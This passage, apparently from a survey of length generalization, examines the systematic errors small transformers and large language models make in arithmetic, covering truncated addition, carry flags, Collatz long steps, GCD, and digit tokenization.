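In multiplication modulo 101, a model trained on three-digit numbers stayed at about 1 percent accuracy on longer ones, as predicted. But the share of its answers that matched the truncated formula fell from 86.6 percent at four digits to 54.5 percent at nine, a decline that accuracy alone would not have revealed. For modular addition, the share of matching answers stayed above 90 percent for every modulus.

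The rows for 50 and 200 are a mild problem for the theory. Both numbers divide 10,000, so the extra digits don't affect the right answer, and a model that ignored them would keep its accuracy. These models lost up to nine percentage points, so they evidently do not ignore the extra digits completely here, even though the theory fit the results for ordinary addition perfectly.

### Which step does the work?

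Xu and colleagues base part of their argument on a universal approximation theorem. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) proves a version for transformers with trainable position encodings, which can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences if the inputs stay within a bounded range. The theorem is about what some choice of weights can represent, and that includes both true addition and truncated addition. Both fit every training sum perfectly, as does a function that adds short numbers correctly and answers 7 to everything longer. The theorem can't explain why training arrives at one of these functions and not another.

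The revised paper now uses the theorem only to show that the failure on longer numbers doesn't come from a lack of capacity. That seems fair for absolute embeddings, but it doesn't carry over to relative ones, because *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* (2022) proves that transformers with standard relative embeddings can't approximate some continuous functions, however large they are.

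The key step in deriving the formula concerns column n + 1. The answer digit there was always 0 or 1 in training, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the model's prediction doesn't depend on the two operand digits in that column. But those operand digits were always 0 in training, so the training data contain no information about what happens when they change. The conclusion follows only if training favours functions that don't depend on inputs that were constant in training. Their models' outputs suggest that it does, but the proof has to assume it.

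The same gap appears with numbers shorter than the training numbers. A model trained on sums whose longer operand has four digits has never seen two zeros in column 4, yet it needs that case to add three-digit numbers. In the proof, the case is a natural part of the pattern, and the model got it right. But the model trained only on pairs of four-digit operands, the exception in the previous section, often failed on three-digit sums. Universal approximation applies equally to both models, so it can't explain the difference.

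Chen and colleagues state the underlying problem as a "no free lunch" theorem. Any two functions that agree on all short inputs have the same average error on long inputs, when the average is taken over every task consistent with the short ones. The data alone therefore give no reason to prefer true addition to truncated addition, so any preference has to come from the architecture or the training method.

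### Inputs that never change

A simpler mechanism may explain the preference. A linear model could have a separate input for each digit in each slot, which is 1 if the digit is there and 0 if it isn't. The input for "1 in the thousands column" is 0 throughout training. The training signal for a weight is proportional to its input, so this input's weight gets no signal. It keeps its random initial value unless the training method includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights towards 0.

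The input for "0 in the thousands column" is frozen at 1 throughout training, so its weight gets the same signal as the model's bias (the constant a network adds whatever the input is), and training can't separate their effects. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, show that the weights attached to a frozen input in a linear network get exactly the same updates as the first layer's biases. They also prove, for two kinds of linear network, that if the initial weights are small enough, the last layer's bias learns the constant first. The frozen input then ends up with almost no influence.

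For more complicated functions, Abbe and colleagues measure simplicity by degree, the number of variables multiplied together in a term. Suppose the variables are all 1 or −1, the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄, and x₁ is always 1 in training. The function x₂ + x₃x₄ fits the training data just as well, has terms of lower degree, and doesn't contain x₁. They prove that one simple type of network tends toward the lowest-degree function that fits the training data. In experiments with three functions of 15 variables, transformers with absolute embeddings also learned functions very close to the lowest-degree ones.

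Chen and colleagues extend this approach to a much simplified form of attention that depends only on position. With absolute embeddings, training leaves the weights for unseen positions at zero. Relative embeddings use the same weight for all pairs of positions at the same distance, so short inputs also train the weights needed for longer ones. The model then extends correctly if and only if the target doesn't depend on distances that never occurred in training. Xu and colleagues describe the same contrast between the two kinds of embedding, but Chen and colleagues derive it from how training changes the weights. Applying the idea to addition, they suggest that training only on three-digit numbers may lead a model to ignore later digits, while a few five-digit examples would force it to use them.

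The mechanism doesn't transfer to a GPT without further argument. In a padded GPT, only the combination of digit and slot is new, so we can't say that the relevant weights received no training. A plausible reason the model still ignores the column is that attention is limited. Attention on digits that are always 0 in training leaves less for the digits that determine the answer, so training should tend to move attention away from the zeros.

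The preference for low degree also has known exceptions. Abbe and colleagues found that very large learning rates can weaken it, and that it may fade in transformers with causal attention, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. GPTs use causal attention, so a perfect fit in one small GPT does not guarantee the same fit in another.

The account predicts the result of the experiment suggested in the previous section, where the thousands digit is always 5 in training. The simplest function that fits such data ignores the thousands digits and adds the numbers as if both digits were 5. If training selects that function, the model should answer 1349 + 2705 with 11,054. A model that treats unfamiliar digits as zeros would give 1054.

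## Why does a model that has seen every digit rule still fail on one more digit?

In Shintani's experiment, models fail on longer sums even though their training data contain every rule those sums require. The experiment tests one possible reason for the failures described so far, which is that the models had never seen the rules they needed.

### Two hundred rules

Column addition needs one rule for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 rules. For example, 4 + 7 with an incoming carry of 1 gives 2 and a carry of 1. Shintani trained small GPTs on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The units column never receives a carry, so it covers only 100 of the rules, but the tens column covers all 200. A short program that stored these rules and applied them from right to left could add numbers of any length.

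This also makes an ordinary test on held-out sums easy to misread. Shintani gave such a program only the rules that occur in a random 80 percent of the two-digit sums, and it answered the other 20 percent perfectly. When the sums with sustained carries were held out instead, it couldn't answer any. A random split therefore tests little beyond rules that the training data already cover.

The models are tiny even by the standards of this field. The first has one layer and vectors of 16 numbers, or about 3,000 weights by the estimate used earlier, which makes it 27 times smaller than the addition model of Xu and colleagues. Later experiments use two layers and vectors of 32 numbers, or about 25,000 weights. The models write their answers in the normal order, and each answer has one more digit than the operands. Shintani tested them on five suites:

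| Suite | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit | 49+07=056 | Nothing (these are the training sums) |
| Layout only | 049+007=0056 | The same sums, written with three digits |
| No carry into the hundreds | 241+320=0561 | Nonzero hundreds digits |
| Carry into the hundreds | 289+173=0462 | A carry from the tens as well |
| Carry into the thousands | 782+289=1071 | A nonzero thousands digit in the answer |

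### The same sum in a different layout

With absolute position embeddings, the model got 92.0 percent of the two-digit sums right, but 0.08 percent when the same sums had an extra zero in front of each number.

The failure is less surprising when we count slots. In 49+07=056, the plus sign is in slot 3 and the answer is in slots 7 to 9. In 049+007=0056, slot 3 holds the units digit of the first operand and the answer is in slots 9 to 12. All nine original slots have new roles, and the last three digits of the answer are in slots that no training sum reached.

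Shintani tried several other ways of encoding position, including one that gives digits of the same place value the same position information. None got more than 0.06 percent of the layout-only suite exactly right. These were simplified versions of published methods, so the result is weak evidence about the originals. Several of the variants had also not mastered the training sums, so it's hard to learn much about extrapolation from them. One got only 42.9 percent of those sums right, and a model without any position information got 9.4 percent.

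Only training on both layouts helped, raising accuracy on the layout-only suite to 44.26 percent. But that suite no longer tested generalization, because the training data now included every sum in it. Accuracy on the two-digit layout fell to 58.9 percent, so the model had trouble fitting both layouts at once. It still got no genuine three-digit sums right in the suite without carries into the hundreds.

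*Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (Yudin, 2026) gives better evidence that layout alone can cause a collapse. Its model was much wider, with vectors of 128 numbers, and was trained to add modulo 97 inside a line of text. It got 99.0 percent right when the sum was at the start of the line, but only 0.7 percent when the sum started eight characters later, where guessing would give about 1 percent. Yudin then trained models on sums that started anywhere from character 10 to character 70, with an extra penalty for giving different answers to the same sum. These models learned to ignore position only within the range that training had varied. They scored 97 to 98 percent at the tested positions between 16 and 64, but only 8.0 percent at position 8 and 5.7 percent at position 0.

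The padding in the 2023 paper gave four-digit sums the same layout as three-digit ones, so the collapse doesn't contradict that paper's exact formula. Shintani's model is in a similar position after training on both layouts. It has now seen the three-digit layout, but only with zeros as the hundreds digits of both operands. If the earlier finding carries over, its answer to a genuine three-digit sum should not depend on the hundreds digits.

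### The hundreds digit as a carry flag

When two numbers below 100 are added, the hundreds digit of the answer always equals the carry from the tens column. It is 1 in 4,950 of the 10,000 cases and 0 in the rest. By the previous section's argument, a model could learn this digit as a yes-or-no signal for a carry, which Shintani calls a carry flag. In 241 + 320, the tens column produces no carry, so the flag would be 0, but the correct hundreds digit is 5. The full truncation formula would give 0061 instead of 0561.

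Shintani compared the model's scores for the two candidate digits. On sums like this one, the flag digit scored on average 288.0 higher than the true digit. With a carry into the hundreds, the gap was 98.9. The softmax function would turn a gap of 288 into odds of about 10^125 to 1 in favor of the flag digit. These are averages, but the model got the top two digits of the answer both right in only 0.02 percent of sums without a carry into the hundreds, and in none of those with one.

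Training on targeted examples, which showed that the hundreds digit isn't just a carry, reversed the average preference, so that it favoured the true digit by 109.9 and 105.2. After training on the same amount of duplicate data, the preference still favoured the flag, by 335.9 and 101.7. In the suite without carries into the hundreds, 68.9 percent of answers had the right top two digits after training on the targeted examples, compared with 0.12 percent after training on the duplicates.

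Other studies suggest that models treat the top digit of a sum as a special case. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer model learned the first answer digit, which is always 0 or 1, much faster than the others. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), models that wrote the answer in reverse also learned the top digit first. A carry flag is therefore easy to learn whether the model writes the answer forwards or in reverse.

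The flag does not fully describe how Shintani's model behaves. The thousands digit of the answer was always 0 in training, so a model that strictly followed the truncation formula would never get the top two digits right in the thousands-carry suite. Shintani's model got them right 4.1 percent of the time. Shintani also reports averages and accuracies, but not how often the whole answer matched a formula, so the experiment supports a strong bias toward the flag digit but not an exact rule like the one in the 2023 paper.

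### Right at the top, wrong at the bottom

Although the targeted examples fixed most of the upper digits, exact match in the suite without carries into the hundreds rose only from 0 to 3.3 percent. Of the answers whose top two digits were right, just 4.8 percent also had both lower digits right. This is the reverse of the truncation error, where the lower digits are reliable.

To find out what was missing, Shintani continued training a one-layer model, whose carry problem had already been repaired, with four kinds of extra data in equal amounts. The table shows the exact-match percentage, averaged over five seeds.

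| Extra data | No carry into the hundreds | Carry into the hundreds | Carry into the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0 | 41.6 | 39.0 |
| Upper digits only | 32.6 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Lower digits only | 39.6 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| Lower digits, given the correct upper digits | 54.1 | 70.0 | 58.5 |

More training on the upper digits barely helped, so they were no longer the main obstacle. Training on the lower digits helped more, especially when the examples paired them with the correct upper digits. Shintani concludes that the model could produce the upper part of the answer but couldn't attach the right lower part to it. A plausible reason is that the model writes the upper digits first, so it has to predict the tens after an upper part that never occurred in its original training.

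The kinds of data ranked in the same order in the two-layer model, where the best kind gave exact match of 71.6 to 75.3 percent. That kind beat the lower-digits-only data on every suite in all five seeds.

These results don't fully match those of the carry experiment. The control models here got 31.0 percent of the first suite right, compared with 3.3 percent for the models that had just received the carry examples, so the starting model must already have had considerably more repair. Shintani describes the failures as a sequence of stages, but the evidence comes from separate experiments with different starting points, not from following one model throughout.

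### Errors in the tens digit

In the two-layer model, 95 to 97 percent of the wrong answers with the right top two digits had only the tens digit wrong. In these errors, the tens digit was on average 2.1 too low when the tens column produced no carry and 1.3 too high when it did. Shintani interprets this as a systematic error whose sign depends on the carry.

But random mistakes would have the same signs on average. If a column produces no carry, its answer digit tends to be high, because fewer digit pairs add up to a low total. With random operands, it averages about 6.1. If the column does produce a carry, the answer digit is what remains after subtracting 10, and it averages about 2.8. A wrong digit picked at random from the other nine differs from the true digit *d* by an average of 5 − 10*d*/9. That is about −1.8 without a carry and +1.9 with one, close to what Shintani measured. The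 position of these errors is clearly systematic, but the signs alone are very little evidence that the wrong values are too.

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained models to multiply four-digit numbers. The remaining errors were almost always off by exactly one, whereas random wrong digits would be off by one only about a fifth of the time.

Shintani's repair experiment is more informative than the signs. In the thousands-carry suite, the hardest, adding examples designed to correct the direction of the tens errors raised exact match from 66.4 to 82.2 percent over ten seeds, and beat the control in nine of them. Another set of examples, which targeted the tens digit but not the direction of its errors, reached 76.7 percent. In the suite with a carry into the hundreds, this second set did slightly better than the first, with 85.8 against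 85.5 percent. These results are good evidence that the tens digit was the remaining weak spot, but there is less evidence that the direction of the error was what mattered.

### What a successful repair can prove

Counting a model's errors usually can't identify their cause, because several causes can produce the same pattern, as with the tens digits. A targeted repair tests a specific cause, so the carry-flag hypothesis could have failed. The repair also had a specific effect, improving the upper digits while leaving most of the lower ones wrong.

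How much a repair proves depends on the control. An example can contradict the carry flag only if at least one operand has a nonzero hundreds digit, because otherwise the hundreds digit of the answer is the carry. None of the duplicates had such an operand. The comparison therefore rules out extra training as the explanation, but any three-digit sums might have worked as well as the specially chosen ones. A control with the same number of random three-digit sums would have settled this. The comparison between kinds of lower-digit data has a better control, because the alternatives were also relevant to the task.

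A failed repair is harder to interpret, because the diagnosis behind it may still be right. Quirke and Barez worked out how their one-layer model computes each digit and predicted from this that it would fail when a carry passes through several columns, which tests confirmed. A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), reports that training a one-layer model on more examples of such carries sped up learning but didn't reduce the final error. Two-layer models trained on the same kind of data mostly reached more than 99.999 percent accuracy on addition at their trained length. The diagnosis was therefore right, but the smaller model apparently couldn't use the extra examples to become more accurate.

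The evidence for these repairs comes from one author, Shintani, and one family of very small models. Yudin's results support only the part about layout. The repairs also can't show how the network computes its digits. Shintani reports that the targeted carry examples shifted the model's attention from the lower digits to the upper ones. This fits the carry-flag interpretation, but Shintani doesn't trace the flag to particular weights.

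### How small models represent digits and carries

Several other researchers have looked inside small arithmetic models, though mostly using numbers of the length the models were trained on. They tend to find that the model treats the sum of a column and the carry into it separately.

Quirke and colleagues describe the one-layer model as checking only whether the next column to the right produces a carry by itself. This explains why it answers 0901 to 555 + 446 instead of 1001. The tens digits add up to 9, which doesn't produce a carry by itself, so the hundreds digit stays at 9. However, the two papers describe the algorithm somewhat differently. The pseudocode in the earlier one checks two columns to the right and would give 0001. In the accurate two-layer models, the internal vectors fall into three groups, for columns that produce a carry, columns that don't, and columns that add up to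 9 and so depend on the column to their right.

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, similarly found that different parts of two-layer models trained on three-digit sums handle different steps of addition. The first layer separates columns that add up to 10 or more from the rest, and the second separates columns that need a carried 1 from those that don't. The last block then adds the 1. When Kruthoff switched that block off, digits that needed a carry usually came out one too small, while most other digits stayed correct.

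Models don't always separate the steps of addition so clearly. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two models that both add two-digit numbers correctly. One, trained to use as few attention links as possible, reads the corresponding digits in its first layer and attends to carry information in its second only when there is a carry. The ordinary model spreads its attention widely over the input.

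Finding a quantity in a model's internal vectors also doesn't prove that the model learned to compute it. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained simple classifiers to read features of a number from a network's vectors. For remainders that depend only on the last few digits, the classifiers worked just as well on an untrained network. This result doesn't apply directly to carries, because a carry can depend on several columns, but changing the vectors still gives safer evidence than reading them.

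Carries in multiplication can be much larger than 1, and they went up to 30 in the data Satariyan and colleagues used. Their model represents the carry into a column as an angle on a ring. At the position where the model predicts the digit for one of the middle columns, they replaced the vector with one from another product that had a different carry. In up to 84 percent of cases, the model then wrote the digit that the other carry implied. The researchers couldn't fully separate the carry from the column total that includes it, but the model clearly uses the information on the ring.

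Layout also had a large effect here, even though none of the numbers were longer than those in training. With a space between the digits, the best of three models got 89 percent of the products right, while a single model trained without spaces got 1 percent. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that each space gives the model a position where it can work out the next digit without also having to represent the previous one.

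Retrieving the right numbers and adding them can be separate steps as well. In *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026), the operands were sometimes numbers and sometimes variables whose values appeared earlier in the sequence. The model used the same block to add them modulo 59 in both cases, and given only the two operands, that block got 99.94 percent of all pairs right. The training data included random padding so that the model couldn't rely on values being in fixed slots. Each number was a single token, so the task involved no columns or carries, but the result shows that a transformer with absolute positions can reuse one calculation for inputs from different places.

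Kruthoff's experiment with longer numbers comes closest to showing what goes wrong inside a model given extra digits. The model trained on three-digit sums, padded to leave room for six digits. Halfway through training, it attended to the matching digits in all six columns and got about 20 percent of six-digit sums right. The truncation formula would give zero, so this model, which uses rotary embeddings, evidently made some use of the additional digits. But its vectors separated carries less clearly in the three unfamiliar columns than in the familiar ones. With further training on three-digit sums, some attention patterns in the unfamiliar columns broke down, and six-digit accuracy fell to 2 percent.

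The model had learned most of what it needed for longer sums, but nothing in its training rewarded retaining it. When Kruthoff mixed just 100 six-digit sums into about 150,000 three-digit ones, a new model that could attend to the whole input in both directions reached 93 percent accuracy on six-digit sums, with clear attention patterns in all six columns. A GPT-style model with causal attention gained much less, reaching 59 percent with 500 six-digit sums and getting worse at three-digit ones.

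## What happens when a calculation needs more steps than the model has learned?

Adding longer numbers takes more steps because there are more columns to add. Separating the effect of length from the effect of extra steps requires a calculation where numbers of the same length can need different numbers of steps. François Charton and Ashvni Narayanan (2025) studied one in *Transformers Know More Than They Can Tell*. When an input needed more steps than their models had learned, most of the wrong answers matched the result of stopping the calculation too early.

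### Long Collatz steps

In a Collatz sequence, an odd number n is followed by (3n + 1)/2 and an even number by n/2. A long Collatz step starts from an odd number, goes up until it reaches an even number, and then halves until the result is odd again. Charton and Narayanan write k for the number of upward steps and k′ for the number of halvings. Charton's example in *Mathematical Discovery* is 11, which goes up to 17 and 26 and then down to 13, so k = 2 and k′ = 1. Starting from 53, the sequence goes up once, to 80, and then halves four times, to 40, 20, 10 and 5. The total number of upward steps and halvings is therefore three for 11 and five for 53, although both numbers have two digits.

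Each upward step multiplies n + 1 by 3/2, so the result of the whole calculation is

((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

For 53, this is (81 − 1)/16 = 5.

The numbers of steps depend on how n ends in binary. k is the number of 1s at the end, so k = 2 for 11 (1011 in binary) and k = 1 for 53 (110101). Charton and Narayanan also prove that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits determine k′. A given pair (k, k′) therefore applies to one in every 2^(k+k′) odd numbers. A quarter of odd numbers have the pair (1, 1), and one in 32 has (1, 4), as 53 does.

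The experiment used 56 models, one for each number base from 2 to 57. Each model had four layers to read the input and one to write the answer, and was trained on about 300 million examples. The inputs were random odd numbers up to 10^12. There are 500 billion of these, far too many to memorize. The test used 100,000 numbers from the same range.

### The same order in every base

Accuracy ranged from 25 percent in base 3 to 99.7 percent in bases 24 and 32. It was generally higher in even bases than in odd ones, most of which ended up near 56, 71 or 82 percent.

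The same values recur because the models learned the same classes of inputs in the same order. They first learned the pair (1, 1), which gives 25 percent accuracy, and then (2, 1), which raises it to 37.5 percent. Learning (1, 2) and (3, 1) raises it to 56 percent, and learning (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) raises it to 72 percent. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the classes a model had learned and below 1 percent on all others.

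The models tend to learn more common pairs first, but frequency can't be the whole explanation, because they learn (3, 1) before (1, 3) and each applies to one odd number in 16. Charton and Narayanan suggest that the models learn to distinguish inputs using one more binary digit at a time. With three digits, a model can tell apart the endings 001, 101, 011 and 111. The most common pairs for these endings are (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 1), which are exactly the ones learned at the 56 percent stage.

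It is unclear how a model using an odd base can detect a binary ending. In base 32, the last token alone gives the last five binary digits, but in base 27, whether a number is odd depends on every digit. Charton and Narayanan tested whether models could learn to convert numbers between bases, and only 8 of 108 reached 98 percent accuracy. In all eight, one base was a multiple of the other.

### Too few halvings

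The result of a long Collatz step is always odd, but a quarter of the base-27 model's answers were even. Even numbers made up 88 percent of its errors, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected from random guessing. In about three quarters of the errors, the answer was exactly the right one multiplied by 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two.

This model had learned up to three halvings for inputs with k = 1, two for k = 2, and one for k = 3 and k = 4. If an input needed more, the model gave the result after the largest number of halvings it had learned for that k. For 53, this rule gives 10 instead of 5. Charton notes that the answer is eight times too large for an input with k = 1 and k′ = 6. The rule predicted the model's exact wrong answer for 99 percent of the inputs to which it applied.

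The expected rate of these errors can also be calculated from the frequencies of the pairs. The table gives the calculated percentage followed by the measured one for each of five models.

| Base | Most halvings learned for k = 1, 2, 3, … | Rule's answer for 53 | Accuracy | Power-of-two errors, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 40 | 25.0 / 24.8 | 25.0 / 24.9 |
| 11 | 1, 1 | 40 | 37.5 / 37.3 | 37.5 / 37.2 |
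| 19 | 2, 1, 1 | 20 | 56.3 / 55.9 | 31.3 / 30.9 |
| 27 | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 10 | 71.9 / 71.4 | 21.9 / 21.6 |
| 9 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 5 (correct) | 82.8 / 82.6 | 14.1 / 13.8 |

Numbers as small as 53 almost never appeared in training, but the rule depends only on a number's binary ending. The number 1,000,000,053 has the same ending as 53, and the rule gives 187,500,010 for it, twice the right answer.

Like the formula for ignored high digits in addition, this rule predicts both which inputs fail and what the model answers. It also holds for models that use different bases and so receive the same number as completely different tokens. For example, 53 is the two tokens 1 and 26 in base 27, and the four tokens 1, 2, 2 and 2 in base 3. Models in different bases that have learned the same pairs should give the same wrong number, so a majority vote among them wouldn't correct it.

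How far a model gets is harder to predict. The paper reports 70 percent accuracy for base 7 in one set of results and 37 percent in another. Both are among the usual levels, so researchers could list the possible error patterns before training but would have to test the trained model to know which pattern it follows.

### Even bases and longer upward runs

In an even base, odd numbers end in an odd digit, and the models learned to end their answers that way. They therefore rarely gave exact power-of-two multiples, which are even. Of the base-26 model's 10,675 errors, only 328 were exact multiples, but another 6,004 were within 0.1 percent of one. A random answer would fall that close less than 1 percent of the time. Most of these near multiples were off by 1, 13 (half the base) or 169 (13 squared). About 2,500 other answers fit the pattern except that they were one or two digits short. Together,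 the patterns cover 81 percent of this model's errors.

A different rule applies when k itself is too large. The model then usually answers as if k were the largest value it has learned and k′ were 1. The base-19 model, for example, had learned up to three upward steps. The number 15 needs four (to 23, 35, 53 and 80), then four halvings to reach 5. Three upward steps and one halving would give 53/2 = 26.5, which isn't a whole number. Stopping the upward steps too soon always leaves an odd number, so the rule can give only an approximate answer. It accounts for 82 percent of such errors in base 26, 90 percent in base 19 and 92 percent in base 27.

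Charton and Narayanan say their analysis accounts for 97 percent of errors on average. They say more cautiously in their abstract that in over 90 percent of failures the model does the right calculation with the wrong number of steps. Both figures include approximate matches, so they are less strict than the exact results for odd bases.

The two best models made very few errors, and these differed from the other models' errors. In base 24, the model got 243 of the 100,000 answers wrong, mostly for inputs with many upward steps, and it was always wrong when k was 11 or more. But 84 percent of its wrong answers were within 1 percent of the right one, and on average about half the digits were correct, usually those at the beginning and the end. In one case, only the sixth and seventh of ten digits were wrong. The best models tended to fail on the same inputs in different bases but gave different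 wrong answers, so the task largely determines which inputs they fail on, but not which wrong answers they give.

### Is the difficulty in the loops or the arithmetic?

Charton and Narayanan conclude that the limit is "the loops, not the arithmetic", meaning that the model struggles to determine how many times to repeat each operation. Once it has learned a pair of repeat counts, it gets almost every input with that pair right, even with numbers in the hundreds of billions.

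To test this, Charton and Narayanan trained models to output only k and k′. Models in bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 were always right, but those in odd bases always answered k = k′ = 1 and never exceeded 25 percent accuracy. This supports the idea that the loops are difficult, but it is puzzling that most models did better on the full calculation, which depends on the same two numbers. Charton and Narayanan suggest that training gets stuck on the constant answer. That answer gets both numbers right for a quarter of the inputs and at least one right for three quarters, so small changes to the weights bring little improvement.

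The loops are in the calculation, and the network doesn't have to repeat any steps. For inputs with k = 1, the answer is (3n + 1)/4, (3n + 1)/8 or (3n + 1)/16, depending on whether there are one, two or three halvings. A model could learn these as separate formulas and use the one that fits the input. The study compares inputs and outputs without examining the models' internal calculations, so "stopping early" describes the answers and not necessarily how the network computes them.

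Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained models on a single Collatz step, which has no loops, and given enough data they reached full accuracy in all six bases tested. This is only weak evidence that the loops are the problem, because all six bases were even, and Charton and Narayanan's models got at least 97 percent right on the long step in those same bases. Training models on a single step in base 27 or base 11 would be a better test.

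The distinction between loops and arithmetic is also less clear than it sounds, because carrying is a kind of loop. When calculating 3n + 1 in base 6, the carry from each digit of n depends only on that digit. In base 8, the carry from a 2 or a 5 also depends on the carry it receives, so a carry can affect a long run of digits. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that about 410 training numbers were enough for 90 percent accuracy in base 6, compared with about 6,200 in base 8. Models in bases 8 and 16 with slightly too little training data made more errors on odd inputs as these runs got longer.

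### The greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer models to find it for numbers up to a million. Three rules describe almost all their answers:

- The model gives the same answer to all pairs with the same GCD.
- The GCDs it gets right are products of prime factors of the base. In base 10, these are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100.
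- For any other GCD, it gives the largest of these numbers that divides the true one.

For 105 and 120, whose greatest common divisor (GCD) is 15, the base-10 model outputs 5. It can identify multiples of 5 from the last digit, but no fixed number of final digits shows whether a number is divisible by 3. The model was right on 84.7 percent of random pairs even though it could produce only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100, because small GCDs are by far the most common. About 61 percent of random pairs have a GCD of 1.

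As with Collatz steps, the models learned whole classes of inputs at once. The base-30 model, for example, learned the GCDs 25, 50, 75 and 100 together. With longer training or different training data, some models also learned primes that don't divide the base, and the first and third rules still held.

The rules broke down when Charton trained models on data in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common. A base-10 model still grouped the inputs in the same way, but its answer for each group kept changing. At one point it answered 1 for all pairs with a GCD of 1, 3, 7 or 9. After another 300,000 training examples, it answered mostly 11 or 19 for the same pairs, and its accuracy on random pairs had fallen from 81 to 6 percent. After 300,000 more, it answered 73. In base 1000, a single version of the model eventually gave 18 different answers within one group. The errors followed a fixed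 rule only when one GCD in each group was much more common than the others.

The same explanation could apply to the Collatz models. Half of all numbers whose binary form ends in 0101 need exactly three halvings. A model that has learned to recognize this ending but not the digit before it would do best by always halving three times. Three is then both the most halvings it has learned and the most common number among the inputs it can't tell apart. The rule for large k also fits, because the models fall back on the most common pair among inputs with many upward steps.

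Making five halvings more common than three in the training data would show which explanation is right. Charton and Narayanan changed the frequency of k, but not of k′. When they made all values of k from 1 to 16 equally common, accuracy in base 27 fell from 72 to 1 percent, so the usual mix of easy and hard inputs seems to matter for learning in odd bases. In base 24, accuracy rose from 99.7 to a rounded 100 percent, presumably because the model saw more of the long upward runs it had been getting wrong.

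### Rare steps and unseen steps

The Collatz errors are in-distribution errors at the edge of what the models had learned, because the test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers. They therefore aren't strict evidence about length extrapolation. The three-digit addition models were never trained on a nonzero thousands digit, but the base-27 Collatz model was trained on roughly nine million examples with one upward step and four halvings, and still gave the answer for three halvings. Even the runs of 11 or more upward steps that the base-24 model got wrong must have occurred about 300,000 times in training. A strict test would leave every number that needs more than three halvings out of training, then test the model on those numbers.

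In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) found a similar error on much rarer inputs. They trained small models to add 1 to a binary number. To get from 1011 to 1100, their main model copied the digits before the last 0, replaced that 0 with a 1, then wrote zeros for the remaining digits. This method doesn't work for 1111, which has no 0 to replace, and the model failed on every number made up entirely of 1s. The largest training set had only 17 such numbers out of 131,072. In 91 percent of all the model's failures, the answer was one zero short, like 1000 instead of 10000. At lower learning rates, the models seemed to use a different method, so the method depends on the training settings as well as the task.

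*PAR* (2026) includes a test of tracking objects through more swaps than any training example had. Accuracy stayed high at 256 swaps, eight times the trained length, but fell to chance at 512, which the paper attributes to absolute position embeddings. The errors could still be systematic, even at chance accuracy. For example, a model that stopped tracking after swap 256 would give the arrangement at that point, which would match the final arrangement only about as often as a guess.

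## Do large language models make systematic errors on long numbers?

Large language models make several kinds of systematic error on long sums, mostly involving carries or how the two numbers line up. Xu and colleagues' small models ignore the leading digits, but none of the studies below reports this error in large language models.

Outsiders don't know which sums GPT-4 or Claude saw in training, so it is hard to tell when a number is longer than those the model was trained on. A wrong answer to a nine-digit sum may be an out-of-distribution error or an error on a kind of sum the model has seen many times. The length of a number is also ambiguous, because many of these models read several digits as one token.

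### Where one token ends and the next begins

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and their tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three from the left. In the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the operands become 830|208|0 and 352|945|6, and the answer becomes 118|315|36. The groups in the answer therefore cover different columns from those in the operands. Commas fix this by making the groups start from the right, as in 8,302,080.

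Singh and Strouse (2024) measured the effect in *Tokenization counts*, using 90 sums with operands of seven to nine digits and eight worked examples in each prompt. GPT-3.5 got 75.6 percent right without commas and 97.8 percent with them, and GPT-4 got 84.4 and 98.9 percent. Other separators, such as # or $, worked about as well as commas, so the gain didn't come just from a familiar way of writing numbers. Adding separators that kept the left-to-right groups didn't help, which rules out the extra tokens as the explanation.

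In a larger set of 1,300 sums, most of GPT-3.5's errors occurred in the 400 sums where the answer was longer than both operands. When the numbers were written without commas, it got 8.25 percent of those 400 right, compared with about 94 percent of the rest. In 365 of its 367 wrong answers to those 400 sums, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong.

The fourth digit may be difficult because the digit groups in the answer don't line up with those in the numbers being added. In the example, the first groups add up to 830 + 352 = 1182, and a carry makes this 1183. The first token of the answer can hold only 118, so the model has to begin the next token with the leftover 3. Singh and Strouse also attribute the difficulty to this mismatch, but they don't trace how the model computes the digit.

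Large language models make highly systematic errors on long numbers, in that the lengths of the numbers predict which sums will probably fail and which digit will be wrong. The value of the wrong digit was mostly random, though it was slightly more likely to be off by one.

The number of carries did not visibly affect accuracy. However, nearly all the remaining errors, with or without commas, were off by one. Almost all of these off-by-one errors were in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next group would arrive.

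### Looking one column ahead

Because language models usually write a sum from left to right, they have to anticipate carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that the models look only one column ahead.

For 147 + 293, a model can get the first digit right by looking only at the hundreds and tens. The tens add up to 13, which produces a carry whatever the units are, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9 and produce a carry only if the units do. The units add up to 12, so the correct answer is 402, but a model that ignores the units has to guess whether to start with 3 or 4.

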